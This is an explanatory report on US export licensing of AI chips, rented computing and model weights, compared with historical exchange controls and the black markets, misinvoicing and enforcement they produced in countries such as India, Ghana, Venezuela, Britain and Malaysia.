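# Export licensing of AI chips and model weights, and whether it can be enforced against black markets

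## What does an export license for chips or model weights control, and why compare it with currency control?

An export license is official permission to send a controlled item to a named recipient, in one transfer or a set of transfers. Governments have long required such licenses for arms and for goods with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, the United States has also required them for the fast chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, grants or refuses the licenses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows BIS to keep a list of controlled items, prohibit unauthorized transfers and require licenses (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). China is the main target. BIS described the aim of its 2022 and 2023 rules as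 restricting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make advanced chips critical for military advantage.

Export licensing also rations a scarce good, because only buyers with a license can legally get it. Many states rationed foreign currency this way in the twentieth century, under what economists call exchange control, and black markets in currency followed. That history is useful for thinking about chip licensing.

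### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

*Part 734*, which sets the scope of the Bureau of Industry and Security's export regulations, defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner. Sending a file abroad over the internet therefore counts, as does flying a server out of the country. A reexport takes an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country, even if the item doesn't move.

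If a company in California ships a server full of AI chips to a data center in Malaysia, that is an export. If the data center then sells the server to a buyer in China, that is a reexport. If it instead sells the server to a firm across town, or keeps it but puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer. BIS treats a server that only passes through Malaysia on its way to China as an export to China.

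US law still applies to a server when it is reexported or transferred within a foreign country, even though it has left the American seller's hands and is far from any US customs officer. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, cover everything located in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is. They also cover many advanced chips made in foreign factories, if specified US technology or software was used to make the chip or the plant that produced it. BIS calls this the foreign direct product rule, and for advanced computing chips it applies to every destination. Without this rule, a chip could go from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in China and never come under American law.

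Whether an item covered by the regulations needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters that since November 2023 they have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a restricted destination, even when the company itself is located elsewhere. The restricted destinations are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Katten, in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), lists China, Iran, Belarus, Cuba and North Korea among them. An exporter therefore needs a license to send advanced chips to the London subsidiary of a company headquartered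 in China.

### Chips, rented computing and model weights

A government that wants to limit a foreign company's use of AI could require a license at three different points.

A government could license the chip, a physical object that usually travels inside a server and has to cross a border to reach a foreign buyer. Once it arrives, the buyer has its computing power for as long as the chip works. Nearly all of the US system concerns this kind of transfer.

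An export license could also cover computing time. Remote access means using chips in someone else's data center over a network, by sending in data and programs and getting back the results. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations, since the provider ships or transmits no commodity, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the agency's departure from that advice a significant policy shift. Companies had built a business on the old position. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as data centers there supplied computing to Chinese firms that could not lawfully buy the chips themselves.

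In November 2026 BIS moved to close this route by regulating the hardware. Suppliers and holders of advanced chips now need a license if they know that the chips will serve a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies from restricted destinations. The supplier or the data center has to apply, not the Chinese customer. BIS also says that its earlier rules already covered some of these arrangements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls that claim contestable, and WilmerHale doubts whether the 2018 act supports everything in the new rule.

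The third point is the finished model. Model weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, stored as a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. A developer who sends the file abroad keeps a perfect copy, unlike an exporter who ships a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the file private. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text on weights was still in the published regulations in August 2026. The November rule removed it, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms. The United States now has no license requirement aimed specifically at model weights.

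Chips, computing time and model weights are partial substitutes. Chips supply computing time, which developers use to produce weights. A company that can't get chips may try to rent them, and a company that can do neither may look for a model that somebody else has trained. Requiring a license for one therefore increases demand for the other two.

### Measuring a chip

To say which chips need a license, BIS needs a measure of speed. It uses total processing performance, or TPP, which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits that each number in the calculation takes up). Nvidia's H100, a chip that became a standard part of AI data centers after its release in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

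TPP of the H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800.

Multiplying by bit length puts low-precision and high-precision arithmetic on one scale. A chip that performed half as many operations a second, but on 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, would have the same TPP.

BIS calls the total TPP of a group of chips its aggregate TPP. The November 2026 rule on data centers applies above an aggregate TPP of 12 million, or about 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. TechCrunch calculated a similar figure of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeated. Analysts often express computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply it. A chip with twice the TPP of an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents.

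TPP is a convenient but rough measure because it leaves out how quickly a chip can fetch data from its memory, which can matter as much as arithmetic speed for running large models. The H200, for example, has about the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory. BIS's January 2026 rule for chips of the H200 class set separate ceilings on TPP (21,000) and memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes a second).

### US chip controls since 2022

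- October 2022: BIS introduces license requirements for advanced computing chips, and for equipment to make advanced chips, with China as the target.
- October 2023: In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security revises the controls; Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that they now take in less capable chips and extend licensing to 43 countries.
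- January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing of chips, limits that vary by country and the control on model weights; four months later, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* relates, it tells its officers not to enforce the rule.
- January 2026: For exports of H200-class chips from the United States to China and Macau, BIS replaces a presumption of denial (refusal unless there is a strong reason to approve) with case-by-case review, subject to conditions.
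- November 2026: BIS extends licensing to chips in data centers that rent computing to companies from restricted destinations, adds license requirements for several countries including Malaysia and Singapore, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS has both loosened and tightened its controls. In January 2026 it made it easier to apply for a license to sell a fairly powerful chip to China, and ten months later it made it harder to rent the same chip in Malaysia to a Chinese company.

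### The comparison with exchange control

Under exchange control, people need official approval to buy, sell or hold foreign currency. An importer who wants dollars to pay a foreign supplier applies to the central bank or a ministry, which sells dollars at the official rate to the applicants it approves. Where that rate makes dollars cheaper than they would be in an open market, people want more dollars than the state is willing to sell, and some of those who can't get them officially will pay more elsewhere. Economists call trade in a licensed good outside the licensing system a parallel market. Some governments tolerate this trade, but where it is illegal, it is called a black market.

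Suppose the official price of a dollar is 10 pesos and the parallel price, on the street, is 15. The premium is the percentage by which the parallel price exceeds the official one, here 50 percent. An importer with a license for 1,000 dollars pays 10,000 pesos for currency that others would buy for 15,000. The difference of 5,000 pesos is the license rent, the gain a license holder makes just by obtaining the license, because the licensed price is below what others would pay.

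Export controls can create the same kind of premium on a server of AI chips. A buyer with approval, or in a country where none is necessary, gets the server at the ordinary price, while a buyer in China whom the rules exclude may be willing to pay much more. The percentage difference is the premium, and whoever can buy at the lower price and resell at the higher one collects the rent. *The Economics of Compute Export Controls*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the controls for creating "rents captured by smugglers and intermediaries" at the expense of American chip designers. It also claims that traders always respond to such barriers with more creative routing and never with less trade. A premium alone cannot establish this much stronger claim. A high premium shows that smuggling would pay, but it also suggests that smuggling is costly or risky, because if anyone could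 do it freely, competition among smugglers would drive the price back down towards the ordinary one.

Under both export licensing and currency control, an official decides who may obtain a scarce good for which others would pay more. But a state with currency control is usually trying to conserve its foreign currency, while the United States is trying to keep a capability from a rival.

The comparison with currency control is analytical and has no established place in the literature on chip controls. The established precedent is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of technology to the Soviet bloc. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Girish Sastry, an AI policy researcher, treats the denial of AI chips as the latest stage of that strategy. CoCom is closer to the chip rules in purpose,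 but currency control is closer in one part of the mechanism, where private buyers compete for official approvals while a second price forms outside the official system. Currency is also uniform, which makes its black-market premium comparatively easy to observe, whereas smuggled servers may differ from one another.

Comparing the systems raises three questions. The first concerns allocation, or who gets the good and on what grounds when officials approve less than buyers want. Licensing officials have trouble even judging how large the demand is. BIS expected its January 2026 policy change to bring about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they do not face a presumption of denial. The earlier count of applications must therefore have left out buyers who saw no point in applying. The second question concerns delay, or how long applicants wait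 for an answer and what they lose by waiting, given that a chip may be out of date within a few years. The third concerns evasion, or how much of the good reaches the people officials meant to exclude, by what routes, and at what premium.

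## How did currency licensing ration foreign money, and why did black markets follow?

Governments usually turned to exchange control when they were running short of foreign currency. A country earns dollars mainly by exporting and spends them mainly on imports, and if it spends more than it earns, its central bank makes up the difference from its reserves. A government in this position can let its currency fall, which makes imports more expensive, or cut its own spending. It can also hold the official price of a dollar and decide who may buy. *Parallel Exchange Rates in Developing Countries* (Kiguel and O'Connell 1995) draws on World Bank studies of eight countries. It reports that where governments kept tightening the controls and put off devaluing or cutting spending, the illegal market tended to grow until it mattered to the whole economy.

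### How officials handed out the dollars

To ration foreign currency, a government first has to collect it. Exporters must sell their foreign earnings to the central bank, or to a bank acting for it, for local money at the official rate. Officials then rank importers' applications for the currency and approve as many as the supply allows, while the other applicants wait or go without.

India is a useful example because economists have described its system in detail. The country controlled foreign currency under the Foreign Exchange Regulation Act of 1947 and then under a second Act of 1973. After a currency crisis in 1956–57 it also rationed nearly all imports. Bhagwati and Srinivasan (1975), in *Import Control Policy*, set out how this worked at its peak, around 1965:

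1. Every six months the Ministry of Finance estimated how much foreign currency the country would have. It took off what it needed for debt repayments and embassies, and then usually for food, fertilizer, petroleum and defense.
2. The government divided the rest into blocks. Some went to ministries for state-owned enterprises, some to an Iron and Steel Controller, and some to private firms for raw materials, spare parts and components.
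3. A firm that wanted to import something needed a certificate from one agency that the goods were essential to its production. A second agency checked whether anyone in India made them. If so, it refused the import, whatever the Indian product cost and however poor it was.
4. A licensing authority, in most cases the Chief Controller of Imports and Exports, issued the license. The license often listed each permitted item with its value, and a manufacturer could not legally sell either the license or the goods to anyone else.

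Officials were supposed to favor the most important uses. Bhagwati and Srinivasan found that they hardly ranked uses, apart from overriding matters such as defense, because every industry had some claim to priority. Officials fell back on giving firms fair shares, in proportion to their capacity, workforce or past imports. They also knew little about the firms. The directorate that handled larger manufacturers had more than 5,000 plants on its books in 1965 and poor figures on their capacity. Yet it often decided what mix of materials a plant should import.

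Applicants waited five to seven months for decisions on ordinary imports and a year and a half for decisions on machinery, according to the economist Arvind Panagariya in the recorded conversation *Arvind Panagariya and Shruti Rajagopalan Talking Trade*. He said that photographic equipment needs bulbs that soon burn out, and that a firm with a license for the equipment but not for new bulbs ended up with equipment it couldn't use.

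Bhagwati and Srinivasan blamed the delays partly on the lack of real priorities. Officials who couldn't say which application mattered more asked for more information instead of deciding. Applications that needed clearance from several directorates went to them one after another, which made the wait longer. Files also tended to sit with junior clerks until someone paid a bribe, and newcomers and honest applicants were slow to pay.

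### Why a second price appeared

Suppose that at an official price of 10 pesos to the dollar, exporters hand over $100 million in half a year and importers want to buy $250 million. If some of the importers left without dollars would pay up to 25 pesos per dollar, the parallel rate settles at around 25, a premium of 150 percent over the official price.

*Anatomy of Exchange Control Regimes* (Bhagwati 1978) sets out the textbook account, in which the low official price creates the shortage. Importers want more dollars because dollars are cheap, and exporters bring in fewer because each one earns them only 10 pesos. The street price of 25 pesos is therefore higher than the price that would balance supply and demand without controls, so part of the premium comes from the controls themselves.

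Buyers of imported goods rarely benefit from the cheap official dollar. An importer who got dollars at 10 pesos sells in the same shops as one who paid 25, and has no reason to charge less. Some evidence comes from India, where the devaluation of the rupee in June 1966 made licensed imports more expensive to bring in. Bhagwati and Srinivasan report that the premium on several imports fell sharply while final prices rose little. They concluded that firms had already been charging as much as buyers would pay, so the added cost came mostly out of license holders' profits.

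A black market also needs sellers. Kiguel and O'Connell list exporters, tourists and people who work abroad and send money home. All of them can get 25 pesos on the street for a dollar that the central bank would buy for 10. An exporter can smuggle goods out, or declare a lower price than the foreign customer paid and keep the difference abroad. Licensed importers can also become sellers by buying more official dollars than they need and reselling the rest.

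This makes the shortage worse. When the premium rises, more exporters stop handing over their dollars, so the central bank has fewer to sell. It approves fewer applications, more importers go to the black market, and the premium rises again. Kiguel and O'Connell cite a study by Kamin of forty large devaluations, in which recorded exports fell as the premium rose before the devaluation and recovered quickly once the devaluation brought the premium down. Changes in the premium affected recorded exports more than changes in the inflation-adjusted official exchange rate did. Much of the apparent fall was therefore probably exports moving from legal to illegal channels. Chip licensing does not have this weakness, because Nvidia does not have to sell its chips to the state at a low price.

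People also buy dollars to protect their savings, so trade alone doesn't explain the premium. If they expect a devaluation, they rush to buy first, and the parallel rate jumps within days or weeks. In Tanzania the premium reached nearly 800 percent shortly before the devaluation of April 1986. A large black market in currency seems to require controls on moving savings abroad. In Indonesia, Uruguay and the African countries that used the CFA franc, people could move savings abroad legally, and the premium stayed small or nonexistent despite high tariffs, import quotas and a good deal of smuggling.

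The size of the premium varied enormously between countries. The figures below, from Kiguel and O'Connell, are year-end premiums on the black market.

| Country | Median, 1970–79 (%) | Median, 1980–89 (%) | Highest year-end figure, 1970–89 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 1.0 | 1.3 | 9.9 |
| Colombia | 4.4 | 12.7 | 28.3 |
| Kenya | 16.8 | 15.2 | 44.9 |
| Venezuela | 0.4 | 75.2 | 213.0 |
| Tanzania | 95.5 | 214.3 | 809.1 |
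| Ghana | 66.3 | 142.0 | 4,263.7 |

Belgium ran two exchange rates at once from 1957 to 1990, and its premium was below 10 percent at the end of every year in the table. Premiums tended to be high where governments ran large deficits and printed money to cover them. Prices at home rose while the official price of a dollar stayed the same, so buying dollars at that price became a better bargain every year.

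### The competition for licenses

Firms will spend money competing for licenses because a license brings its holder a rent. Krueger (1974), in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, called this competition rent-seeking and argued that economists had left it out of their estimates of the cost of import controls.

The form of the competition depends on how officials allocate the licenses. If they give each factory a share in proportion to its capacity, as India often did, an owner may build more capacity even when existing machines stand idle. If they divide licenses for consumer goods among all importers who apply, too many small importing firms enter the business. If they use their own judgment, firms send people to the capital, move their offices there, hire officials' relatives or pay bribes. Krueger saw bribes as more than a transfer of money, because people will spend years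 on qualifications and then wait unemployed for a government job that brings in bribes.

Suppose a license is worth 3 million pesos and ten firms have an equal chance of getting it. Each firm can reasonably spend up to 300,000 pesos trying, so the ten together could spend 3 million. The winner may still make a large profit, but the country has used up 3 million pesos' worth of travel, staff time and unneeded factory space to decide who gets the license.

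Krueger concluded that import licensing always costs a country more than a tariff that reduces imports by the same amount, because a tariff leaves no licenses to compete for. Bhagwati later pointed out that lobbies may also spend money competing for a share of tariff revenue, though perhaps less than they would spend on licenses.

Krueger also estimated that rents in India in 1964 totaled 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 percent of national income, including 10.3 billion rupees from import licenses. A government inquiry, the Santhanam Committee, had said that import licenses were worth between 100 and 500 percent of their face value. To be cautious, Krueger assumed they were worth only 75 percent of the value of the imports.

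For Turkey in 1968, she used actual prices from a sample of goods covering about a tenth of imports. The goods cost 547 million lira on arrival and 1,443 million after duties, taxes and landing charges, and they sold at wholesale for 3,568 million. After allowing wholesalers a 50 percent markup, she valued the licenses at 1,404 million lira, about two and a half times the goods' cost on arrival. Imports were 6 percent of national income, so if the sample was typical, the rents on all imports would be about 15 percent of gross national product.

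Krueger called both estimates rough. They measure the value of the rents, and she thought it difficult or even impossible to observe how much people had spent competing for them. Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, put the cost of rent-seeking at 30 to 45 percent of India's national product in 1980–81. They included controls on capital, goods and labor as well as trade, and they assumed that people spent the full value of the rents trying to get them. If people spent only half that much, the true cost would be half as large.

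### False invoices

An importer who can buy dollars at the official rate can get more of them by lying about a price. Suppose the official rate is 10 pesos to the dollar and the black-market rate is 25. The importer is buying machinery for $1 million, and the foreign supplier agrees to invoice $1.2 million. The importer applies for $1.2 million at the official rate, pays the supplier the true price, and sells the other $200,000 on the black market.

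Cost of the extra dollars: 200,000 × 10 = 2 million pesos

Proceeds on the black market: 200,000 × 25 = 5 million pesos

Gain: 3 million pesos

The machinery arrives as usual, so an inspector would have to know its true price to notice anything wrong. An exporter can make the same gain by declaring $200,000 less than the customer paid and selling the undeclared dollars for 25 pesos each instead of surrendering them at 10.

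Customs duty makes it less profitable to overstate an import's price. With a duty of 30 percent, charged at the official rate, the extra $200,000 on the invoice costs the importer 600,000 pesos in duty, and the gain falls to 2.4 million. At a duty of 150 percent, equal to the premium, the gain disappears. If the duty is higher than the premium, the importer does better by understating the price to save duty and buying the missing dollars on the black market.

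In 1964 Bhagwati compared Turkey's record of its imports for 1960 and 1961 with the export records of five trading partners, including Germany, Italy and the United States. Where the Turkish figure was much lower and he could find no statistical explanation, he inferred that importers had understated their prices. Bhagwati (1978), in *Illegal Transactions and Exchange Control*, explains why they would do this. Duties on the goods were rarely below 10 percent and went up to 30, while the black-market premium had rarely exceeded 15 percent. The gaps were also concentrated in manufactures, especially machinery, which is often made to order and has no standard price for customs officers to check.

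He and two colleagues later made the same kind of comparison for 28 developing countries in 1966. Industrial countries recorded more imports from 26 of the 28 than those 26 recorded as exports to them. Freight and insurance explained some of the gap, but after a 10 percent allowance for them, 20 countries still appeared to be understating their exports. The evidence for overstated imports was much weaker, with only seven countries showing a clear excess. Bhagwati thought customs officers watched imports more closely and duties discouraged overstatement. On these figures, money left the official system more often through understated exports than through padded import invoices like the one in the example above.

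This method shows that something is wrong more reliably than it shows how much. Nitsch (2017), in *Trade Misinvoicing in Developing Countries*, points out that the two countries' records may differ for innocent reasons, such as a ship changing destination mid-voyage. If both sides enter the same false price, the records agree and the comparison misses the fraud. In national totals, overstated and understated invoices can cancel out. Nitsch concludes that estimates of the total depend so heavily on their assumptions that they are largely a matter of faith.

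### India, Ghana and Venezuela

In India, the premium on imported goods was often close to 100 percent during most of the 1960s. The black-market premium on the dollar was 74 percent in 1966. A parliamentary committee found people applying for licenses with forged certificates, false records of past imports and turnover figures from complicit accountants. Some license holders illegally resold what they had imported. Bhagwati and Srinivasan thought this resale often did some good, because it moved materials from firms that received them by formula to firms that could use them.

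Ghana's system broke down much more completely. Corruption was already open in the 1960s. An inquiry after the 1966 coup reported that a trade minister, Kwesi Armah, had required all import license applications to come to him personally and had charged 10 percent of the license's face value, with discounts in special cases. Bhagwati allowed for some exaggeration by the new regime but considered the account plausible.

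The black-market premium on foreign currency in Ghana was 50 percent in 1974 and more than 2,000 percent in 1982. At 2,000 percent, a dollar cost 21 times as much on the street as at the central bank, so an exporter who obeyed the law gave up about 95 percent of its street value. Smugglers took most of the cocoa crop, Ghana's main export, to neighboring Côte d'Ivoire. Kiguel and O'Connell report that tax revenue collapsed as a result and that reserves fell nearly to zero. Recorded exports dropped from 23.9 percent of national output in 1970 to 11.6 percent in 1985. By the early 1980s the official rate had almost no influence on prices in the shops, and officials had little foreign currency left to hand out.

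Ghana's government had a political reason to put off devaluing. The country had devalued heavily in 1971, and a military coup followed immediately. Kiguel and O'Connell think the memory discouraged later governments from trying again, whether or not the devaluation had caused the coup.

In Venezuela, many companies bought dollars at the official rate and imported nothing. A state commission called CADIVI ran the licensing system from 2003 until the government replaced it in 2014. By December 2013 it was selling dollars at 6.3 bolivars, while they sold for about ten times as much on the black market (Reuters, 2013). At those prices a company could buy $1 million, sell about $100,000 of it on the black market to recover what it had paid, and keep the rest.

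The interior minister, Miguel Rodríguez Torres, told Reuters he believed shell companies made up more than 40 percent of CADIVI's buyers that year. He said other buyers had imported half of what they promised or falsified prices, and that some CADIVI officials must have been accomplices. CADIVI had sold businesses about $33 billion so far that year. His estimate was a share of buyers, some of whom bought much more than others, so the shell companies' share of the money may have been different.

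The blog post *There IS Too Much Money To Be Made In THe Bolivarian Revolution* (2014) reports that two other senior officials, former planning minister Jorge Giordani and former central bank president Edmée Betancourt, both said shell companies had received $20 billion in 2012 alone for imports that never arrived. The Venezuelan press has also quoted them giving totals of $25 billion to $30 billion, and neither had published details by August 2014. The true loss is therefore uncertain, though the government itself put it in the billions of dollars.

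The Caracas newspaper El Nacional (2014) found that in 2012 CADIVI had approved $61.7 million for half a dozen companies that a group of young businessmen had set up between late 2009 and mid-2011. A week later El Nacional (2014) described a trade in newly formed companies, which their founders sold or rented to people who wanted to apply for CADIVI's dollars. India's officials, by contrast, had at least tended to favor firms with a record of past imports or a real factory.

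### The case for the controls

Exchange control can do some good in a crisis. If savers panic and the country has a single fixed exchange rate, the central bank must sell them dollars until the panic ends or its reserves run out. If controls keep savers out of the official market, their demand pushes up the parallel rate instead of draining the reserves. Importers of food and fuel can still buy dollars at the official rate, so shop prices rise more slowly than they would if the currency fell.

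Mexico's experience in 1982 partly fits this account. When the government created a second, market-based rate for financial transactions, that rate shot up past the level where it later settled. The official rate, which covered most trade, moved four months later and by much less. But capital flight was larger after the change than before, partly because the government sold dollars to hold down the market-based rate as well.

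Kiguel and O'Connell judge that such systems work best in the first six to nine months of a crisis. After that, people find ways to move dollars between the two markets, and prices begin to follow the parallel rate. Governments often kept the controls for much longer. Venezuela introduced an earlier set in 1983 as a three-year program and kept it for six years, during which inflation rose from about 10 percent to roughly 30. Kiguel and O'Connell also cite a comparison of countries by Barro and Lee, in which a 10 percent premium goes with almost half a percentage point less economic growth a year. That doesn't prove the controls slowed growth, because the deficits and inflation that produce a high premium can slow it too.

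Defenders also argued that licensing kept scarce currency for essentials. India did put food, fertilizer, fuel and defense first, and it cut imports of consumer goods heavily. Indian factories then began to make many of those goods, often with imported materials. Materials and parts for what one study classed as luxuries made up 7.6 percent of all imports in 1961–62 and 8.5 percent two years later. Bhagwati and Srinivasan thought the government could have kept out luxury imports just as well with quotas or very high tariffs on those goods, without licensing everything else.

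They were equally skeptical that licensing protected small firms from larger rivals that might outbid them in an open market. When currency suddenly ran short, small firms took the deepest cuts, while larger firms with good connections lost much less.

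## Did monitoring and punishment contain the black markets in currency?

Governments with exchange controls expected people to cheat, so they checked invoices against payments, opened mail, watched travelers and sent offenders to prison. This policing seems to have worked best where cheating brought little profit or where most of the money passed through a few banks. Where dollars sold for much more on the black market than at the official price, the gap narrowed mainly when the government let the official price rise.

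### Paperwork and opened letters in Britain

Britain controlled foreign currency from 1939 to 1979, first under wartime regulations and then under the Exchange Control Act 1947. The Treasury set policy, the Bank of England ran the system, and commercial banks handled most ordinary transactions. The Bank of England's *The U.K. exchange control*, a history of the system, explains how officials in wartime tied payments to real shipments:

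- An importer filled in two copies of the application to pay a foreign supplier. If the payment came before the goods, one copy went to customs, where officials later matched it with the other copy and the record of the goods' arrival.
- An exporter gave customs a form when the goods left. The buyer had to pay within six months, and a bank then certified on a duplicate of the form how the money had arrived.

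These checks could catch an importer who bought dollars and imported nothing, as many companies later did in Venezuela. They could also catch an exporter who left all the earnings abroad. They were much less effective against a false invoice, because the customs form and the bank's certificate would show the same false price.

Customs officers therefore had to judge what goods were worth. According to The National Archives' *Board of Customs and Excise*, they inspected evidence of the value of imports, and later kept a special watch on exports such as diamonds, machine tools, furs and works of art. From 1973 they also investigated the export practices of some British members of multinational companies. A company that sells to its own foreign subsidiary has considerable freedom to set the price.

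Cash could also leave the country by post. In October 1947 a Treasury minister told Parliament, whose debates are recorded in Hansard (1947), that customs would need about a dozen extra officials to examine letters and parcels. The same minister confirmed in Hansard's *Postal packets customs examination* that postal workers opened even small business envelopes addressed to the United States to look for banknotes. The Postmaster-General later said in Hansard's *Letters customs examinations* that nobody kept a record of customs' requests to open outgoing letters. Without that number, we cannot calculate how often a search found anything.

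The government changed travelers' annual allowance of foreign currency as its reserves rose and fell. The allowance was £100 for an adult in 1945, zero from October 1947 to May 1948, and £25 in 1952. As late as 1976, the Treasury had airports warn their staff that it was an offense for British residents to buy, sell or keep foreign currency without permission. Hansard (1976) reproduces the notice.

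Britain made private firms do much of the checking. A minister reported in Hansard (1976) that it had about 40,000 "authorized depositaries" that year, including banks, stockbrokers and solicitors with permission to handle foreign securities. The state's own staff was much smaller. Hansard's *Exchange control* lists 750 people at the Bank of England, at a cost of £13 million in the year to March 1979, and 24 at the Treasury, of whom seven were enforcement officers.

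Investigators used search warrants in just two exchange-control investigations in 1979, according to Hansard (1979). That could mean that few people cheated or that officials rarely caught them. Some of the earlier prosecutions were over very small amounts. The World Gold Council's *The Case of Emile Katz* (1949) describes a man who appeared in court for keeping a lump and two small sheets of gold that he should have offered to the Treasury.

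### Prison and detention in India

India similarly required exporters to declare that they had received the full value of their goods or would receive it within a set period, according to a judgment on the legal database Indian Kanoon. But India relied more heavily on the threat of punishment.

Under the Foreign Exchange Regulation Act of 1973, courts could imprison offenders, and for some offenses a judge needed an "adequate and special reason" to impose less than six months. Anyone who failed to pay a penalty could go to prison for up to two years. These provisions appear in *Foreign Exchange Regulation Act 1973* (1973), a copy of the law on the trade portal Eximguru. The section headings in the Mizoram Legislative Assembly's copy include a "presumption of culpable mental state", meaning a court assumes the accused intended to break the law unless they prove otherwise.

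The Conservation of Foreign Exchange and Prevention of Smuggling Activities Act of 1974 went further by allowing the government to detain suspected smugglers and currency dealers without trial, usually for up to a year. Because the detention was meant to prevent future offenses, officials did not have to prove a past one in court.

In 1999 the Foreign Exchange Management Act replaced most of the criminal penalties with civil ones, generally fines of up to three times the sum involved. According to the text on India Code, the official collection of statutes, the government kept its Directorate of Enforcement, with powers of search and seizure. It also kept the detention law. By then India had devalued the rupee and let the market largely set its price, so people had less reason to cheat. We therefore can't tell from the change to lighter penalties whether the heavy ones had worked.

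A simple calculation shows why the same fine can deter people in one country and not in another. Take the importer in the earlier example, who gained 3 million pesos by overstating an invoice by $200,000. Suppose the fine is three times the sum involved at the official rate of 10 pesos, or 6 million pesos, and that an importer who is unlucky also loses the gain. Cheating pays on average as long as the chance of getting caught is below

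3 million ÷ (3 million + 6 million) = 1/3.

If the premium is 15 percent instead of 150, the gain is only 300,000 pesos, and the same fine deters the importer once the chance of getting caught is about 5 percent. At the higher premium, officials have to catch seven times as large a share of the cheats. Prison would be a harsher penalty, but even a long sentence does little to deter cheating if the chance of getting caught is close to zero.

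### Measuring hidden trade

*Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Fisman and Wei, 2004) compared two countries' trade records, as Bhagwati had done for Turkey. It tested whether the gap between the records was larger for goods on which importers had more to gain by lying.

They studied goods that went from Hong Kong to China in 1998, using 1,663 narrowly defined products. For each one they calculated

gap = ln(exports Hong Kong recorded) − ln(imports China recorded),

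where ln is the natural logarithm. They then estimated how the gap changed with China's tax on the product, which was the tariff plus value-added tax and averaged 36 percent. The coefficient on the tax rate was 2.93, so each extra percentage point of tax went with a gap about 3 percent larger.

Suppose Hong Kong records $100 million of exports of some product and China records $80 million of imports. The estimate implies that if the tax were 10 percentage points higher and true trade stayed the same, China would record about $60 million.

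Importers seem to have cheated mainly by understating prices and by describing goods as something similar with a lower tax. Once Fisman and Wei allowed for such relabeling, they found no sign that importers also understated the total quantity. In 1996, for example, the highest and lowest taxes within a narrow furniture category differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap between reported exports and reported imports was 64 percent larger for the most heavily taxed items. In 1997 China made the rates uniform, and that difference shrank to about 3 percent. Policing could explain this only if customs officers had become much better at spotting one particular kind of furniture in the same year.

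Higher taxes had little effect on the gap when rates were low, but a much stronger effect above about 34 percent. Fisman and Wei suggest that evasion may have a fixed cost, such as the risk of a punishment that doesn't depend on the amount evaded, so people evade only when the gain is large enough. The gap grew with the tax even though China had executed some importers and customs officials for tariff evasion in the years before the study.

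The study's data have a serious weakness. Many of the goods that pass through Hong Kong come from elsewhere, and Chinese customs recorded some of them as Hong Kong's own exports. On average, China recorded more imports from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded exports to China. The method can therefore show that cheating rises with the incentive, but it can't measure the total amount of cheating. The study also concerns tariffs on legal goods. A currency premium gives traders a similar reason to lie about prices, but the 3 percent figure doesn't apply to it.

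### Controls that held

Malaysia is probably the best-known success. During the Asian financial crisis, investors, mainly in Singapore, borrowed Malaysian ringgit and sold them for dollars, hoping the ringgit would fall. On September 1, 1998, the government required all sales of ringgit assets to go through authorized firms in Malaysia. It ordered people to bring home ringgit they held abroad and stopped foreigners from taking out their investments for a year. It also fixed the exchange rate at 3.80 ringgit to the dollar, which raised the ringgit's value by about 10 percent.

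Kaplan and Rodrik write in *Did the Malaysian Capital Controls Work?* (2002) that no black-market premium appeared. They quote an IMF report that found few attempts at evasion and no sign of false import invoices.

The government had made enforcement easier by leaving many transactions unrestricted. Importers could still buy dollars to pay for goods, so they had little reason to use the black market. Foreign companies with factories in Malaysia could still send their profits home. Officials mainly had to monitor financial firms, which are far fewer than traders and already keep records for regulators. In February 1999, after less than six months, the government replaced the ban on withdrawing investments with a levy.

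Kaplan and Rodrik also argued that the controls helped the economy recover. They compared Malaysia's first year under controls with South Korea's first year after it asked the IMF for help, which began about nine months earlier. Relative to each country's own past, Malaysia's growth held up better than South Korea's by 5.7 percentage points. When they compared the two countries over the same calendar period, Malaysia did 7.5 points worse. The conclusion depends on whether Malaysia was still in crisis in September 1998 or already recovering.

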